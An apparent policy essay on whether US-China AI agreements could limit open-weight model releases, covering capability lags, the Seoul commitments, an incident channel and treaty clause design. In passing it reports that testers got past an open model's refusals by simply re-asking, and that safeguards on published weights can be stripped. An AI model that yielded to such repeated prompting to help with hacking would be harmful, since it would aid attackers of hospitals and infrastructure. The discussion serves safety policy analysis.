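Training limits fail more slowly than promises to withhold models. Suppose an agreement caps each developer at 10^26 arithmetic operations. One company trains a base model with 8 × 10^25 operations and publishes it, and another company trains it further with the same amount. The resulting model took 1.6 × 10^26 operations to train, although neither company exceeded the cap. Cursor did something similar on a smaller scale when it built Composer 2 on Kimi. A training limit may still slow outsiders down,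 because it keeps the leading companies from creating a model that outsiders could steal or imitate.

### Whether open releases undermine agreements

The case against open releases starts from the fact that nobody can undo them. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, describes the open release of a model that is good at hacking as a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse. Defenders of open weights reply that publication also lets any government inspect the model and lets software makers use it to find and repair their own flaws. An old model therefore becomes less dangerous as the software it could attack gets repaired. This is a fair reply for hacking, though many hospitals and factories are slow to update, but a poor one for biology, because a model that helps someone make a dangerous virus stays dangerous until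 there is a vaccine or a treatment.

People with the weights can also remove the safeguards, though often they hardly need to. When AISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the model occasionally refused a hacking task, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again a few times. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or dual-use biology tasks in an evaluation by the non-profit SaferAI. Hedlin suggests sharing sturdier safeguards with China, and compares this to the United States sharing nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union. Until somebody develops such safeguards, negotiators would be wise to assume that a published model's refusals offer no protection.

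Publishing a model's weights also gives its capabilities to criminals and to countries that never signed a safety agreement. The usual counterargument is that the largest models need scarce hardware. Stored at one byte per weight, Kimi K3.1 Pro fills the memory of about sixteen Nvidia B200 chips, hardware that very few people own.

But an attacker can rent the hardware, and a single attack doesn't need much. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its simulated attack on a company network cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models. The research group Epoch AI found in *Open-weight models* that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes that Firefox's developers had published, but not yet sent to users, into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Scarce chips limit how many attacks someone can run at once, which constrains a military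 more than a criminal gang. That limit also weakens as small models improve. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

Finally, the country that is behind has the most to gain from publishing model weights. An American company that gave away the world's best model would lose revenue and its lead. A Chinese company whose API many Americans won't use loses less by publishing, and it gains customers and attention. China would therefore give up more than the United States by agreeing to withhold weights.

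Open releases also put China at risk, because foreign criminals could use Chinese models to attack its banks, hospitals and power stations. Cheung and Wang report that at the court round table in May 2026, the Beijing academic Gu Lingyun warned that neither the developer nor the regulator can track a model once others have modified it and passed it on. Such worries did not stop the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, though Webster notes that British and American testers had rated recent Chinese models well behind in hacking. The release of GLM-5.3 is stronger evidence, because Z.ai itself warned about the model's hacking ability and the government evidently let the company publish it anyway. Fear of misuse might one day persuade Beijing to accept limits, but it had not done so by the autumn of 2026.

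China's interest in publishing models could also change if its developers caught up. If Kimi overtook Claude and GPT, Moonshot might act on its founder's old view that companies in the lead shouldn't publish, and keep its best model closed even if no agreement required it.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of a promise to withhold a model depends on the capability lag, which is the number of months an open-weight model takes to match a closed model's level of ability. Most estimates published in 2026 fall between three and seven months, but they measure different things.

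AISI found that the open model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, trailed closed models by four to seven months in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. It gave open and closed models the same 70 hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, then matched each open model to the closed model with the closest success rate and compared their release dates. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In simulated attacks on whole networks, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months earlier. AISI treats the network comparison as weaker evidence because it has fewer simulated networks than tasks.

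In October 2026, Epoch AI scored GLM-5.3 on its Cyber ECI, an index of hacking ability, and found it level with the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI found a shorter lag in general ability, averaging four months since January.

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, got a still shorter figure. He used general benchmark scores from the testing company Artificial Analysis to count the days that open models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, he put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177 days behind.

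Another way to estimate the lag between open and closed models is to compare the length of the tasks they can complete. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) fitted trends to METR's data and found that the best closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as the best open ones. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so open models were about 4.4 months behind (5.5 × log₂(1.74)). Open models were doubling theirs faster, every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but fits like these seldom hold for long.

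The lower figures probably understate how far open models trail the frontier. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of results on 17 benchmarks posted on the forum LessWrong, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, which developers can't train for. A researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, writing in the newsletter Interconnects, also suspects that the Artificial Analysis index misses part of the frontier's lead. An agreement about hacking should rely on the hacking estimates. None of these figures measures the lag in biology, where a separate estimate would matter at least as much.

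Averages can also hide sudden jumps. AISI found that two closed models of April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, brought some of the largest advances in hacking it had seen, and it warned that its lag estimate did not predict whether open models would repeat them. Open models had not done so by July. In the joint British and American test that month, the leading American models averaged 76.2 per cent on ExploitBench, according to The Decoder, while Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent. Risky Business News' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* had argued a month earlier that open models left little point in keeping such abilities from the public, which was slightly premature. In September, GLM-5.3 scored about 61 per cent, well above the 40.7 per cent that CAISI had reported for GPT-5.5, though the scoring may not have been identical. On this benchmark, an open model had repeated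 one of the two jumps in about four months.

### A twelve-month promise

Closed developers might all agree to withhold a dangerous hacking ability for twelve months from the day the first of them would otherwise have released it, while open developers make no such promise. If open developers trail by four to seven months, the agreement protects the public only for that long, because anyone can then download a model with the ability. For the remaining five to eight months, the closed developers give up sales without keeping the ability from anyone.

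In general, the protection lasts for the shorter of two periods, the promised delay and the lag. Lengthening the promise from twelve months to twenty-four would therefore add nothing. Bringing open developers into the agreement would:

| Who holds back | When anyone can download the ability |
|---|---|
| Closed developers only | Month 4 to 7 |
| Closed developers only, if their silence slows open developers by three months | Month 7 to 10 |
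| Closed and open developers, each for twelve months after reaching the ability | Month 16 to 19 |

The first row assumes that open developers take as long to reach the new ability as they took to reach earlier ones, and that they publish as soon as they have it. It also assumes that nobody steals or leaks a withheld model, since a theft or leak would end the protection sooner.

Most importantly, it ignores that withholding a model would probably change the lag. Open developers learn from closed models that are on sale, partly by distilling them, and a withheld model gives no public answers to copy. The three months in the second row are invented, because nobody has measured how much of Chinese developers' speed comes from distillation. If most of it does, a promise by closed developers alone would be worth much more than the first row suggests.

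The lag also depends on which open developers join. By Raschka's figures, an agreement that bound Chinese developers but left out Amazon would have moved the date from day 93 to day 177, less than three months later. An agreement that bound only American developers would not have moved the date, because Chinese developers were ahead.

Even four months can help defenders who already have the strongest closed models, such as the partners to whom Anthropic gives Mythos. How much it helps depends on how quickly people install patches. However, Epoch AI's experiment with Firefox shows that a published patch can reveal to attackers where the flaw was.

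### What became of the Seoul commitments

The main promise companies have made about withholding models is in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 and four more joined later. Each promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and to publish a framework explaining how it would stay below them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

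These promises covered open weights. Meta, Mistral, Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) were among the first signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot were not, though DeepSeek and Alibaba did sign a looser set of safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry body that December.

About a dozen of the twenty companies published frameworks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, or soon afterwards. Z.ai was not one of them, although it later worked with Concordia AI on a framework for open-weight risks. No outside body sets the thresholds or checks whether a company has crossed them.

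Some of the frameworks allow a company to relax its safeguards after another developer's open release. Meta's, from February 2025, reserved its strictest measures for a model that would "uniquely enable" certain catastrophes, so they would not apply to a model no more dangerous than one already in circulation. In April 2025, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each rule makes sense for a single company, which would gain little by holding back something people can already download, but together the rules mean that one careless release can lower the standard for everyone.

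Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3 shows the limits of the Seoul promise. Anthropic's researchers got past the model's safeguards with simple techniques, but whether Z.ai kept its promise depends on the threshold it set for itself.

Closed developers have continued to show some restraint. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also scaled back development, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). Amodei also warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. If open models kept advancing during such a slowdown, their lag behind closed models would shrink, and later promises to withhold models would protect people for even less time.

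### The channel between Washington and Beijing

When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the United States and China set up a dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting due in November, and agreed to create a bilateral channel for AI incidents. Their official statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), use nearly the same words, but the American version has "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese one has "AI". The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

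On 11 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he hoped the talks in Shenzhen would set up a channel for reporting risks and let the United States and China share their norms for testing models, according to 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026). Six days later, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

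Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that both sides wanted at least minimum guardrails for AI but hadn't discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation meant to hold the technology back. Bessent said on his return that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin unless a human is involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

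By early December, neither government appeared to have published alert thresholds, shared testing norms or any joint text on open weights. The November talks therefore produced one principle about military use and a general wish for guardrails. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Michelle Ng, 2026) reports that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved and that the two presidents expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

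The military principle concerns what the two countries' own forces do, so open weights hardly affect it. A third country could build an autonomous weapon on a downloaded model, but that would not break either party's commitment.

Open releases affect the incident channel much more. Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. If someone used Moonshot's hosted service to attack a power company, Moonshot could find the account, close it and give the Chinese government useful information to pass on. The attacker who reportedly breached several South Korean banks in the autumn used a DeepSeek model, and if that attacker ran it on private machines, DeepSeek couldn't have seen the attack. It is unclear whether such a copy would count as one of China's models. If it did, China would have to warn about incidents it couldn't observe, and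 if it didn't, the channel wouldn't cover some of the most likely attacks.

China and the United States could fix part of this with little effort by promising to notify each other before powerful open-weight models are published. China's registration rule, in force since October, already requires companies to tell the Commerce Ministry about listed exports. The ministry could notify the US government of upcoming models, and the United States could do the same if its developers agreed to report their plans. A month's notice would not stop anybody from publishing, but it would give software companies time to use the strongest models they had to look for flaws in their software.

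### Whether a licence lets a state make promises

A government can credibly promise that its companies will withhold a model only if it can stop them from publishing it. China's draft export rules would make such a promise from Beijing more credible, because a ministry would make licensing decisions through a set procedure and put them in writing. Beijing could probably have stopped a release before the draft too, as Webster argues, but foreigners would have found it harder to tell whether it had tried.

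Licensing also makes it harder for a government to deny responsibility. When DeepSeek published R1, Beijing could describe the release as the company's own decision. If the Commerce Ministry licenses a model that later helps attackers shut down a foreign hospital, other governments can point to the ministry's approval.

The draft conflicts with an agreement to withhold models, because it promises automatic licences for open-source releases. The ministry would have to drop that promise or move some models to the prohibited list before it could honour such an agreement. It could do either without a new law, but it would be taking away something it has just offered to China's AI companies.

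Two American rules used one of the draft's thresholds, 10^26 training operations, which makes it look like an easy point of agreement, but both rules have since been dropped. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above the threshold, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The second rule, published a week before the revocation, would have required a licence to export the weights of closed models above the threshold, but it exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, so each stronger open release would have freed more closed models from control. The Trump administration withdrew the rule two days before it was due to take effect, according to Cheung and Wang.

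The three measures use the same number for different purposes. Biden's order used it to gather information, the withdrawn rule used it to protect closed American models from foreigners, and the Chinese draft uses it to control exports while exempting open releases. None of them would have kept a developer from publishing weights.

A limit of 10^26 operations would also miss the models that matter now. Kimi K3.1 Pro is probably well below it, and GLM-5.3, which became the best open-weight model at hacking, is much smaller. A fixed limit becomes less strict over time, because developers learn to get the same ability from less computing. Epoch AI estimated that the amount needed for language models halved every eight months up to 2023. At that rate, an ability that took 10^26 operations this year would take about 3.5 × 10^25 next year and 1.3 × 10^25 the year after.

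The United States would have trouble matching a Chinese promise. Cheung and Wang found that it has no legal tool for controlling published weights, and the Chinese legal scholars Zhang and Xu noted the same gap. The order against Fable 5 worked because Anthropic still held the model. American export law generally doesn't cover published information. Around 2000, courts considering the publication of encryption software treated source code as a form of speech, and a company ordered not to publish weights would surely argue that weights are speech too. Congress could pass a law, but a president acting alone could not make the promise on behalf of Amazon or Nvidia.

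Hedlin argues that the United States would negotiate better if it had leading open-weight models. The two governments would then make comparable concessions, and China would have less reason to see a proposal as an attempt to cripple its AI industry. The argument has some merit, although Ergo's lag of 177 days means that any ceiling on ability would still restrict Moonshot long before Amazon. The United States would also have to build an industry of open-weight developers, who would lobby against the agreement.

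An agreement may be easier to reach if the two sides offer different things. China could withhold its most dangerous weights in return for better access to American chips. That would be awkward for Washington, because more chips would help Chinese developers catch up. China may also have little interest in the chips. Bessent said in November that it had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips it can buy under licence.

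### What a clause on open weights would have to define

A clause restricting open-weight releases would first have to define publication. Putting a file on Hugging Face for anyone to download clearly counts. Sending it to 2,000 approved researchers is harder to classify because one of them may repost it. Meta's first Llama model leaked this way in 2023. The clause should also cover leaks, or a government could promise to withhold a model and then let the company leak it deliberately. A duty to secure the weights of any model the clause covers would give the other side grounds for complaint if one leaked.

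The line should probably depend on what a model can do, with computing power used only to decide which models need testing. For hacking, the parties could use a public benchmark such as ExploitBench alongside private tasks that each side writes. They would also have to agree on the test settings, because changing three of them greatly changed the Japanese institute's score for GLM-5.3. Testers should remove the model's refusals first, since attackers will do the same. For biology, the test questions could themselves reveal dangerous information, so the parties might share scores but keep the questions secret.

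If a company trains a published model further and takes it past the compute threshold, the clause should treat the result as a new model and count the compute used in both stages. The clause would also have to state whether a government is responsible for its companies' foreign subsidiaries. Otherwise developers could avoid the clause by publishing from abroad, for example a Chinese company from Singapore or an American one from London.

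Detecting breaches by open publication would be easier than detecting most arms control violations. Anyone can watch Hugging Face and ModelScope, download a suspicious model and test it, and a party that published in defiance of the agreement could hardly deny it. But the breach would be proven only after the damage could no longer be undone. A useful clause therefore needs to require a check before publication. Testers from both sides could examine the model in a secure building, without taking a copy, and record the file's checksum. If the developer later published a file with a different checksum, everyone would know it was not the one tested.

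Training records are harder to check. A run of 10^26 operations would occupy about 30,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for three months, at a typical 40 per cent of their top speed. Inspectors could look for that much activity in electricity use and data centre logs, although a developer could spread the work over many sites or rent chips abroad. Once the weights are public, anyone can count the parameters, but the usual estimate of training computation also requires the number of training tokens, which can't be read from the weights.

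The parties would also want the restriction lifted if somebody else published an equally capable model, because withholding their own models would then lose them customers without protecting anyone. They could agree to do this once testers from both sides had confirmed that the outside model was as capable. But this would give each side a reason to arrange such a release through a friendly company in a third country. Comparing the weights would expose a modified copy of a known model, but not a separate model that the company had trained on the known model's answers.
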